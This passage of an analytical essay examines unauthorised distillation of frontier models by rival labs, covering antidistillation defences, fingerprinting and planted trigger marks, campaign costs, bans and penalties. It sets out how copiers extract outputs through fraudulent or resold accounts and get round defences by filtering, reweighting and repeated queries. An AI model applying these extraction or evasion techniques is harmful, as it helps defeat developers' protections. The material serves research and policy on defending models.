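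Two results on defences give partial evidence of how quickly the gains flatten as the number of answers grows. Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, then replaced up to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The student's maths and code scores stayed within about 3% of their former level, so 7,000 good answers mixed with 3,000 bad ones were roughly as useful for training as 10,000 good ones. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that when a teacher had no defence, asking it again after a wrong answer made almost no difference to the student.

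Both results suggest that a student model soon stops benefiting from more answers to the same kind of question, so blocking part of a campaign may reduce the lab's gains only slightly. We can't tell from either experiment what happens when a lab keeps moving on to new kinds of task, as it presumably would in a large campaign.

Anthropic is in a better position to test this, because it can train student models on the outputs of its own best models. In September it reported that distillation in its own research gave "significant uplift" in tool use, coding, data analysis and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. It didn't name the student model or publish the number of exchanges or the scores. The campaigns in the report range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so "fewer" gives little idea of how many Anthropic used.

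Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a developer can't protect a sensitive subject just by refusing to answer questions about it. Anthropic stands to benefit if copying looks valuable, and outsiders can't check how large the uplift was without the scores.

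### Answers that teach badly

A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, made a teacher favour the ones that would do a student the most harm. Their method adds a bonus to the teacher's usual preference for each candidate word $t$, so that the teacher writes $t$ with a probability proportional to

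$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(t)+\lambda\,\Delta(t)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the ordinary setting for how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. $\Delta(t)$ estimates how much worse a student would do on a test after learning from $t$. The developer can't see the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own to make this estimate.

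Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take a trial training step for every word in the vocabulary, so Savani and colleagues instead make one altered copy of the stand-in, shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the test. A word gets a bonus if the altered copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does.

The experiments used a different model as a stand-in for the student, and the defence still worked. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 70%, training on its answers made the student perform worse. Simply making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only once the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

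This defence makes outputs less accurate and harder to read for honest users. In one example, the teacher correctly works out a painter's monthly sales, but its reasoning starts with strings of unrelated words such as "Aldo drinks fiber." *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) found that on average about 59% of a trace from this defence had no meaningful content.

Savani and colleagues also assumed a copier that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with a copier that makes a modest effort. Routine cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the lost accuracy. When the copier could also make twice as many queries as it had problems, the student recovered almost all of it at the three mildest of the five settings tested. An optional feature of some commercial interfaces added about five more points.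 With that feature and enough queries, the student came close to full recovery at all five settings.

They also make a good argument that such tests should allow a copier at least as many attempts as an honest customer who needs correct answers would make. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so that customer will ask again. A stronger defence leads honest customers to repeat their questions more, which probably also makes a copier's repeated questions less conspicuous.

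Doubling the number of queries at most doubles the cost of a campaign. In the earlier example, the lab would pay $20 million instead of $10 million for material worth $100 million.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that alters the teacher model's word probabilities and substantially weakens student models trained on them. The defence matters less for copying from finished text, and Libon and colleagues note that many providers have already restricted access to the probabilities.

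### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a developer and a copier. The developer moves first and decides how to alter its model's answers. The copier then decides how much to learn from each one. Every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a value $v(x,y)$, which is how much it would help the student on the task the copier cares about. The copier tries to make the average value of its training material as high as possible, and the developer tries to make it as low as possible:

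$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)].$$

$\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the model the developer releases, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the mixture of answers the student effectively learns from after the copier gives some of them more weight. The released model can't differ too much from the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or customers would lose out. The copier can reweight only the answers it has received, and only by a limited amount.

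The main mathematical result is the best move for each side, taking the other's as given:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)},\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}.$$

The developer makes valuable answers rarer, with strength $\lambda$, and the copier gives more weight to the valuable answers it still receives, with strength $\eta$. Substituting the second formula into the first gives an exponent of $(\eta-\lambda)v$. When $\eta=\lambda$, the copier recovers the original mixture, provided both sides value answers in the same way.

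Suppose half of the original teacher's answers are useful to a student and have a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. With $\lambda=2$, the developer cuts the useful share to about 12%. A copier with $\eta=2$ restores the original even balance by giving each useful answer about 7.4 times the weight of a useless one. But it has only about 120 useful answers in every thousand instead of 500, so it needs about four times as many answers to get the same number of useful ones.

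In this example, the defence makes copying more expensive. Even if the whole $10 million cost of the earlier campaign grew in proportion to the number of queries, to about $42 million, the lab would still come out about $58 million ahead.

Antidistillation sampling fits the second formula, with $v$ estimated from the effect on a stand-in student. Because that estimate is slow to compute, Allouah and colleagues propose a faster one, based on how much more likely the teacher is than the stand-in to write a given answer. The formula then becomes a blend of the two models, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$, which they call Product-of-Experts. The teacher avoids answers that the weaker stand-in would be unlikely to write.

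They tested both defences on an ordinary student, which learns equally from every answer, and on a selective one, which follows the first formula. These are the results for GSM8K:

| Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | about 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
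| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | about 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling removed about 41% of the ordinary student's gain over the untrained student's 0.8% score, but only 9% of the selective student's gain. Product-of-Experts removed 13% of the selective student's gain. To get that reduction, the developer gives up five or six points of its own model's accuracy and spends much longer generating each answer. Both reductions for the selective student are far below the 90% in the earlier example, though test scores are a crude measure of monetary value.

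The choice of starting point matters more on MATH. The defences removed 13% and 17% of the selective student's gain over the untrained student. But $G$ includes only what copying adds to a lab's best alternative, and a lab might already have the questions and final answers. If the gain is measured over the student trained on those, the shares rise to roughly 45% and 60%. These figures are very rough because they rest on differences of about two points between scores that each have a standard error of up to about one point.

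Product-of-Experts left the teacher's reasoning easier to follow, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades for whether a reader could check each step. A human who rated 30 of the traces without knowing which defence had produced each one mostly agreed with those grades.

The defences also need careful tuning. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the stand-in with a smaller model from the same family without changing the strength of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. A weaker setting brought it back to about 82%, and the selective student then scored 52%.

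The copier in these tests only reweighted the answers it had, without choosing better questions or buying more answers, so Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what a copier could recover. The game leaves out the cost of queries, which gives the developer most of its advantage in the example above. It also has no penalties and no way for the developer to treat suspected copiers differently from other customers.

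### Withholding the reasoning

A selective copier needs some good answers to select. If the developer removes the useful part from every answer, reweighting won't bring it back.

Jiang compared nine simple defences. Three reworded the answers to different degrees, three mixed in wrong answers, two cut long answers short, and one removed the reasoning and left only the result. Removing the reasoning lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 67.8% to 31.4%. In every other combination of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score. With the heaviest rewording, the student scored slightly higher at maths than with no defence.

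Removing the reasoning didn't hurt the student's coding at all, because a program already sets out the steps of its own solution. This is a problem for developers because Anthropic says coding and the use of software tools are among the abilities copiers most want.

Jiang's measure compares students trained with and without a defence, but compares neither with the student before training. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, so an unchanged coding score could mean either that the defence failed or that the teacher had little to add.

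*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning before anyone sees it. An automatic search tried different instructions for the rewriter and kept those that most harmed stand-in student models. The best instruction lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

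This looks like the best result of any defence here, with a large loss to the copier and a gain for customers. But the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher, and a company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct its outputs.

Allouah and colleagues also examined the rewritten GSM8K answers that Ma and colleagues had released. The rewriter had mostly deleted the reasoning, shrinking the median trace from 240 words to two and leaving 72% of traces with five words or fewer. The student's score fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, not far above the 3.4% that a student reached in the first table with questions and final answers alone. So the experiment mainly confirms Jiang's finding that withholding reasoning works for maths. The rewriting doesn't affect customers who want only the final number, but it removes nearly all the working that others may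 want to check.

Ma and colleagues tested two ways a copier might adapt: rewording the traces and concentrating on their most informative steps. Under both, the student performed worse than it did with ordinary training, as we'd expect if little reasoning was left to recover. A more ambitious copier could try to rebuild the missing reasoning. Allouah and colleagues mention work by Zhang and colleagues in which a separate model reconstructs detailed reasoning from a teacher's summaries and answers, and a student then trains on the reconstruction.

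In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the student generally learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still improved, so summaries are only a partial defence.

Hartman and colleagues tried to remove less because they worried that a copier who notices altered answers can throw them away or ask again. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a reasoning trace have an outsized influence on everything after them. These sentences often make a plan, express doubt or check an earlier step. Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, finds them by measuring how much attention the teacher gives them later in the trace. It then deletes some of them and leaves the problem statement and final answer unchanged.

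TARS edits the trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change. Students did worse as TARS deleted more sentences. A comparison with random deletions indicated that the choice of sentences mattered.

More deletions also make the traces worse for readers. On MATH, another model rated the untouched traces 4.6 out of 5 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.3 after five deletions and 2.6 after thirty. GSM8K traces are shorter, and ten deletions lowered their rating from 4.9 to 3.1.

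TARS also only partly concealed its edits. The lightest edits kept the text much closer to the original than antidistillation sampling did, but they made it less predictable to a language model, which could make the edits detectable. Asking the same question several times helped a copier against antidistillation sampling, but against TARS it didn't help and sometimes made the student worse.

### Fingerprints

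Fingerprinting can give a developer evidence that a lab trained on answers collected from the developer's model. The developer hides a statistical pattern in its model's answers and later checks whether a suspect model has picked it up.

In the method that Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, build on, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. The division changes with the words that came just before. The teacher slightly favours green words, and a student that trains on enough of its text acquires the same habit. To test a suspect, the developer gives it $n$ passages and measures the average probability, $g$, that its next word is green. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a model that never learned from the teacher should average about $\gamma$. The probability of an innocent model scoring $g$ or higher is at most

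$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

If half the words are green and there are 10,000 passages, an average of 51.5% green words gives a $p$ of about 1%, and an average of 52% gives about 0.03%. The developer can estimate $g$ by sampling the suspect model's output, so it doesn't need the model's parameters.

The older version of this method boosts all green words equally, which can make the teacher's writing worse. Xu and colleagues use a stand-in student to predict which green words a real student is most likely to learn, and boost those more. With the teacher equally accurate on GSM8K, this lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01. They found similar improvements for dialogue and code.

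A $p$ of 0.01 isn't strong enough to support sanctions by itself. If a developer used that threshold to test a hundred models that weren't trained on its outputs, it could expect to wrongly flag about one of them. Testing with more passages would strengthen the evidence if the pattern is real.

Ma and colleagues used a different kind of mark. In a tenth of their teacher's traces, they hid a secret trigger that the student learns to associate with a particular response. With an eight-billion-parameter student, they found the mark in all 100 trials using five test questions, with no false alarms. With a three-billion-parameter student, they found it 55% of the time using five questions and 99% using twenty. Three attempts to remove the mark failed and also lowered the students' accuracy.

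Because the mark stays in the text, fingerprinting might catch even a lab that only bought old logs. But a positive result shows only that a model learned from the teacher's outputs, which people post widely online, so the lab could say it had collected them from public web pages. A developer might address this by using a separate key to mark outputs sent to accounts it already suspects.

Fingerprinting doesn't increase the penalty, $F$. It could raise $q$, the chance that a penalty follows detection, if officials are holding back because they lack proof. So far, lack of proof doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since US agencies were confident enough to name six companies but imposed no penalty. If officials come to expect a fingerprint, accusations without one could become harder to make, as with the code snippet in Baliga and colleagues' model.

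### From small students to well-funded labs

The student models in these experiments have one to eight billion parameters, and most learned from several thousand maths problems. A large lab starts with a much better model and collects hundreds of times as many answers or more. We can't extrapolate directly from these results to a large lab, but we can ask which of them depend on the copier being small or careless.

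The results for ordinary students are the least likely to carry over to real labs. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to clean up harvested reasoning and to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. Labs that sort their material this carefully are much more like the selective student in the distillation game. A lab with money can also train a small model on a sample of the answers before it pays for millions more, so it may soon notice if a developer is quietly spoiling them.

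Large labs also mix data from many sources, including their own users and several rival models. Ma and colleagues tested a copier that depends on a single teacher, and Hartman and colleagues assume that the copier never gets clean reasoning from the developer. Spoiled answers probably do less harm when they are a small part of the mixture. The performance of Jiang's student model hardly dropped when 30% of its training answers were wrong. But a lab with four good teachers also gains less from each of them, so mixing reduces both the value of copying any one model and the damage done by that model's defences.

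These defences do not work against some uses of a teacher model. Ma and colleagues studied only students that imitate written answers, and they say other forms of distillation need separate tests. When a lab has the teacher grade its student's attempts, the grades contain no reasoning to remove. The developer could spoil them only by making them wrong, which would seriously harm honest customers who also use the model for grading.

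The experiments generally apply a defence to every user, which forces the developer to keep it mild. A company that can recognise an extraction campaign has an advantage over this setup, because it could give the suspected accounts answers with no reasoning at all and leave its other customers unaffected.

We can make a rough estimate with the earlier example by assuming that the value of the copied outputs falls in proportion to the student's gain in test scores. In Ma and colleagues' GSM8K test, rewriting the traces removed about 86% of that gain. If the developer detects 95% of campaign traffic and rewrites the traces in all of it, the lab loses about 82% of the value. It then gets $18 million of value for the $10 million it spends, a profit of $8 million instead of $90 million. If the possible penalty is $500 million, a less than 2% chance of being penalised after detection would be enough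 to make the lab stop. For coding, where Jiang found that removing the reasoning made no difference, that chance would still have to be about 19%.

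## Estimates of what a campaign costs and what it returns

The examples so far have assumed that a campaign costs a lab $10 million and yields outputs worth $100 million. Published figures allow a rough check on both numbers. The cost is easier to estimate because Anthropic has reported how many exchanges and accounts it found, and its prices are public. The return depends on how good the lab's models would be without copying, and people who have studied that question disagree.

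### The bill for one campaign

The direct cost of a campaign, $c$, has three parts:

$$c = (N \times t \times r \times d) + (A \times a) + W.$$

$N$ is the number of exchanges, $t$ is the average number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per exchange, and $r$ is the official price per token. Labs often pay less than the official price, so $d$ is the fraction of it that they pay. $A$ is the number of accounts, $a$ is the price of each, and $W$ is wages.

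*So you want to steal a model?*, a post on the personal blog zeetwii, estimates the cost of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. Sixteen million exchanges of 8,000 tokens each, at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, come to $3.2 million. The post treats 8,000 tokens as a high estimate, but Nathan Lambert thought 10,000 to 25,000 more likely in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The calculation below uses a short, a medium and a long exchange.

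| Input | February disclosure (three labs) | Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 16 million | 151 million | Reported |
| Tokens per exchange | 2,000, 8,000 or 25,000 | 2,000, 8,000 or 25,000 | Assumed |
| Official price per million tokens | $25 | $25 | Reported for Opus 4.6, assumed for 4.7 |
| Accounts | 24,000 | 10,000 | Reported for February, assumed for Alibaba |
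| Price per account | $30 | $30 | Assumed |
| Wages | $3 million | $1 million | Assumed |

Anthropic reported nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, and the table assumes a second pool of the same size. The wages are for ten engineers at each lab, working for six months at $200,000 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000.

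These inputs give the following bills for the exchanges alone:

| Tokens per exchange | February, official price | February, a tenth of the price | Alibaba, official price | Alibaba, a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | $7.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 8,000 | $3.2 million | $0.3 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| 25,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $94 million | $9.4 million |

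The figures in the official-price columns are probably too high. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens the model writes and less for tokens it reads, and a coding session consists largely of files and earlier messages the model reads. Some of the February traffic may also have gone to cheaper models than Opus.

The discounted columns are realistic because transfer stations usually sell a dollar's worth of tokens for one yuan, a discount of 70% to 90%, according to Qian. Merchants can split one $200 monthly plan among several users, resell other people's unused quota, or exploit corporate and student discounts. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost them almost nothing. NSA, CISA and FBI say the labs themselves also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

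Flat-rate subscriptions could explain a discount of this size. If Alibaba had kept 5,000 accounts running at a time on $200 monthly plans, three months would have cost $3 million, a tenth of the official price for exchanges of 8,000 tokens each. This assumes that the plans' usage limits allowed so much traffic. Free trials would have helped much less, because the $5 credit that new accounts receive buys 25 exchanges of that length.

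Cheap access can cost more than its listed price, because a transfer station can pass off a weaker model as Claude or Gemini. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. A lab that gets genuine answers only half the time pays twice as much for each genuine answer and has to spend staff time separating them from the fakes.

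At official prices and 8,000 tokens per exchange, the February campaigns would have cost the three labs about $7 million combined, including accounts and wages. Alibaba's would have cost about $32 million. At a tenth of the official token price, with accounts included in the station's charge, the totals fall to $3.3 million for the February campaigns and $4 million for Alibaba's. Wages then make up most of the February total, so doubling token prices would raise it by only about a tenth.

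Cost estimates for Alibaba range from under $2 million to about $96 million, which includes the $10 million in the earlier examples. A lab that uses stolen credentials throughout could spend less than the lowest estimate, since someone else pays for the tokens.

### What a ban would have to cost

The February campaigns collected an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If a developer bans every account but lets the lab keep what it has collected, copying stops paying only when

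$$b \ge h\,(v-k).$$

Here $b$ is what the lab loses when an account is banned, $h$ is the number of exchanges it collects through the account before the ban, $v$ is the value of an exchange to the lab, and $k$ is what the lab pays per exchange. Suppose the February harvest was worth $100 million and cost $10 million. Each exchange was then worth $6.25 and cost about 63 cents, so each ban would have to cost the lab about $3,750. If the harvest was worth only $20 million, the required loss per ban is a little over $400.

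Accounts seem to be far cheaper than that. The $30 assumed above is on the high side for a disposable account and allows for an identity check. Qian reports that merchants in Cambodia and Kenya harvested iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which sold for less than $30. Some transfer stations treat bans as an ordinary business expense. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that one of them, CloseAI, lists "ban cost" among its operating costs.

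A developer could also ban accounts sooner. At $30 an account and $6.25 an exchange, it would have to ban each account after about five exchanges. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, so five exchanges would have taken about nine minutes. Catching a campaign that early is hard because the evidence is usually a pattern across thousands of requests.

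The number of exchanges per account varies widely. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. Xiaomi collected around 270 exchanges per account. Zhipu used 273 accounts for its reasoning extraction, and if they handled all 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in that campaign, the average was about 2,800 per account. If each exchange is worth the same as before, a ban would have to cost Moonshot about $300 per account to deter it, and Zhipu about $16,000.

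These calculations use the average value of an exchange, but the last million exchanges of a campaign are probably worth much less than the first million. If accounts were more expensive, a lab might therefore end a campaign earlier, even if it still chose to start one.

### What the lab gets back

A useful set of training examples is cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones. Buying that many tokens from Opus 4.6 at the official price would cost $100,000. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today*, an August 2026 post, that developers' sets for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, contain on the order of a million prompts. At 8,000 tokens each, a set that size would cost $200,000 at the same price.

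Labs collect far more than this partly because they also use the teacher model for work other than generating training examples. Anthropic says most of the 3 million or more exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went to cleaning outputs that Zhipu had already extracted. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and internal infrastructure. Counts of exchanges therefore overstate the number of training examples, though the cleaning and engineering help are also valuable.

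Savings on computing are probably the largest benefit anyone has tried to quantify. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can give a lab several times as much capability per unit of computing, but not the tenfold gain that many Chinese labs would need to match American ones. Epoch acknowledges that its evidence is weak. The fully open Olmo 3 model outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models come close to their larger teachers on many tests, but do worse on those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

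Suppose a lab spends $50 million on computing for a model, and distillation triples what that money can achieve. Without distillation, the lab would have needed $150 million for the same result, so it has saved $100 million. Both inputs are assumptions, but they show that the earlier figure for $G$ is plausible.

The dollar amount may understate what copying is worth to a Chinese lab. Export controls often prevent the lab from buying more chips at the normal price, so copying provides something that money alone would not. Lambert points out that getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

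The $100 million figure could also be too high, because the alternatives against which $G$ is measured are improving. Lambert says that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that builders of open models have had trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest ones. If a free open model could provide 90% of the benefit, copying Claude would be worth $10 million in this example.

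Labs can also pay people for data, as American labs do. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, wrote in Interconnected that China has no equivalent of American data vendors such as Scale and Mercor. One team told him that the local suppliers it tried were poor. CNAS takes the gap as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Xu concludes nearly the opposite, that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, because a data industry needs little capital and would grow once labs wanted its services. Both could be right, since high dependence would raise $G$ this year and a working data market would lower it later.

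Savings on research are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training of models it released. A follower that knew which experiments had worked could avoid much of the remaining spending. But a model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it, and Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training.

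Published training costs don't show how much distillation saves either. MiniMax said it spent $534,700 on rented computing to train its M1 model, which Fortune (2025) compared with outside estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4o. That compares a company's own figure with a guess about a different model. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. Their criticism is fair if the true cost includes what American companies spent on the teacher model. Adding only what DeepSeek itself paid for the data might change the figure little, since even the $100,000 set of examples above is less than 2% of $5.6 million.

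Launching a model sooner also has value. Khawam writes in Just Security that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If a lab with $300 million in annual revenue launched a competitive model two months sooner and earned 20% more in those months as a result, it would gain $10 million. The revenue, the two months and the 20% are all assumptions, but the lab would need much higher revenue for the extra sales to matter as much as the computing.

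Shareholders could gain far more. MiniMax and Zhipu trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and a model's reputation can move their share prices. For a listed lab worth an assumed $10 billion, a 1% rise in the share price adds $100 million and a 10% rise adds $1 billion. These gains overlap with the other benefits, because investors are paying for expected savings and sales, so the amounts shouldn't be added together. A reasonable range for $G$ is therefore about $10 million to $1 billion.

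### How much progress came from copying

The agencies' September advisory describes distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy for developing AI, and bases that judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly reasons that these firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile.

Labs' willingness to run extraction campaigns shows that they expect to gain more than they spend, but the gain they expect might be small. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges can cost as little as $4 million, a company of Alibaba's size would run one for a modest improvement, or even to find out whether it helped.

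CNAS also cites people in the industry, including Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. That is better evidence of dependence than a count of exchanges, but it doesn't show how far behind the labs would be without shortcuts.

Lambert, who has looked most closely at what the data could do, estimated that the February campaigns collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them by MiniMax and Moonshot. He called this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. He still didn't think distillation was crucial to the labs' abilities. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. These attempts take up most of the computing, and the model being trained has to make them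 itself. In August he argued that distillation was becoming less important as labs did more reinforcement learning.

Part of his February assessment is out of date. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, which was reasonable for a number that size. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times as many. Xu's account also needs updating. He expected independent labs to need distillation more than labs inside large technology companies, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any labs of the second kind. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had measured, and Xiaomi of another.

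Fedasiuk thinks the labs developed some advances themselves. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with its own work on "agent swarms", in which many copies of a model divide up a task. These examples show that the labs can innovate, but not how well they would have done with weaker starting data.

The Reuters report that AsiaOne published in November describes the same split. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious interest in the answer it gave.

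The two descriptions may be closer than they sound. If American labs have ten times the computing power of a Chinese lab, and distillation triples what the Chinese lab gets from its own, a gap of about 3.3 times remains. Distillation would then have closed roughly half the gap on a logarithmic scale, so it could be both the largest single factor and one of several.

Directly testing how much copied data improves a model would require training the same model twice, with and without that data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models do better at coding and science than at abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because the labs concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

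### Teachers that came out after the student

The advisory's most specific claims are its lists of which models each lab copied, and the list for DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before that period ended. By 29 January, Fortune (2025) was reporting on the shock R1 had caused.

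Eight of the twelve teachers did not become available until later:

| Teacher on the list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The last three also fall outside the agencies' own period, which ends in mid-2025. Of the remaining four, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough. OpenAI did not use the names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which may refer to GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1 nano from April 2025.

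The most likely innocent explanation is that the agencies meant later versions. DeepSeek released updates to both models during 2025, still under the names R1 and V3, and these could have been trained on outputs from most of the teacher models listed. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of which words models tend to use that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give the method.

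On that reading, the list may be good evidence that DeepSeek copied American models during 2025, but it is almost no evidence about the original R1, the model that made people ask whether China had found a cheaper way to build AI. The list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 seemed to match. Evidence that the original R1 relied on copying has to come from other claims, such as Microsoft's observation in 2024 that people it linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence when Fortune asked.

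The error also matters for the agencies' harder-to-check claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have seen logs that he hasn't, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in July. But the document gets the order of events wrong for DeepSeek, so it shouldn't settle a dispute about timing by itself.

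### The penalty that would offset the gain

A penalty deters a lab if its expected size exceeds $G - c$. The table below uses three values of $G$ from the range above and two values of $c$, the rough cost of Alibaba's campaign at grey-market and at official prices. The last column assumes the cheaper campaign, a 95% chance of detection and the $500 million penalty from the earlier examples.

| Gain from copying | Expected penalty needed if the campaign costs $5 million | Expected penalty needed if it costs $30 million | Chance of a $500 million penalty needed after detection |
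|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5 million | None | About 1% |
| $100 million | $95 million | $70 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | $995 million | $970 million | Even certainty is not enough |

The required penalty depends far more on the gain than on the cost of the campaign. Making the campaign six times as expensive lowers it by at most $25 million, while moving from one row to the next raises it by $70 million or more. Better data on prices and exchange lengths would therefore help less than a better estimate of how well a lab could do with open models, paid data and its own research.

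The same assumption determines how good defences have to be. If there is no penalty and a campaign costs $5 million, a developer would have to destroy half the value of the harvest to deter it in the top row, 95% in the middle row and 99.5% in the bottom row. If Lambert is right that copying is a minor and shrinking help, a lab may be close to the top row, where a small risk of punishment or a decent defence could be enough. But if copying is the core of the labs' strategy, as the agencies say, the threat of the Entity List might not be enough, and officials would have to consider penalties that endanger the company.

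## Field records of how campaigns respond to new models, bans and defences

A lab that stands to gain $1 billion from copying a model should try harder to get access than one that stands to gain $10 million. Developers' reports on real campaigns give some idea of how hard labs try. The two most detailed reports, which Anthropic published in February and September 2026, describe what several labs did when a better model came out, when they lost their accounts, or when the answers they wanted became harder to get.

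### New models

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Customers can usually switch models by changing the model name in their requests, so MiniMax probably kept the same accounts and asked much the same questions.

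NSA, CISA and FBI describe similar behaviour over a longer period. They say Moonshot copied Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, which were released between February 2025 and June 2026. They also say outputs from GPT-4o went into Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Fable 5 went into Kimi K3. Their list also includes gpt-oss-20b, so Moonshot wasn't only after the newest models. OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss-20b, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to copy it.

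The claim about Fable 5 is less reliable than the MiniMax record. Lambert doubted it because of the dates, and it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's September report. Anthropic says only one case of illicit distillation involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempts on Fable it describes are Zhipu's. Most of the customer requests that Anthropic caught Moonshot relaying went to Opus. The agencies may have had evidence from cloud providers or resold logs that Anthropic lacked.

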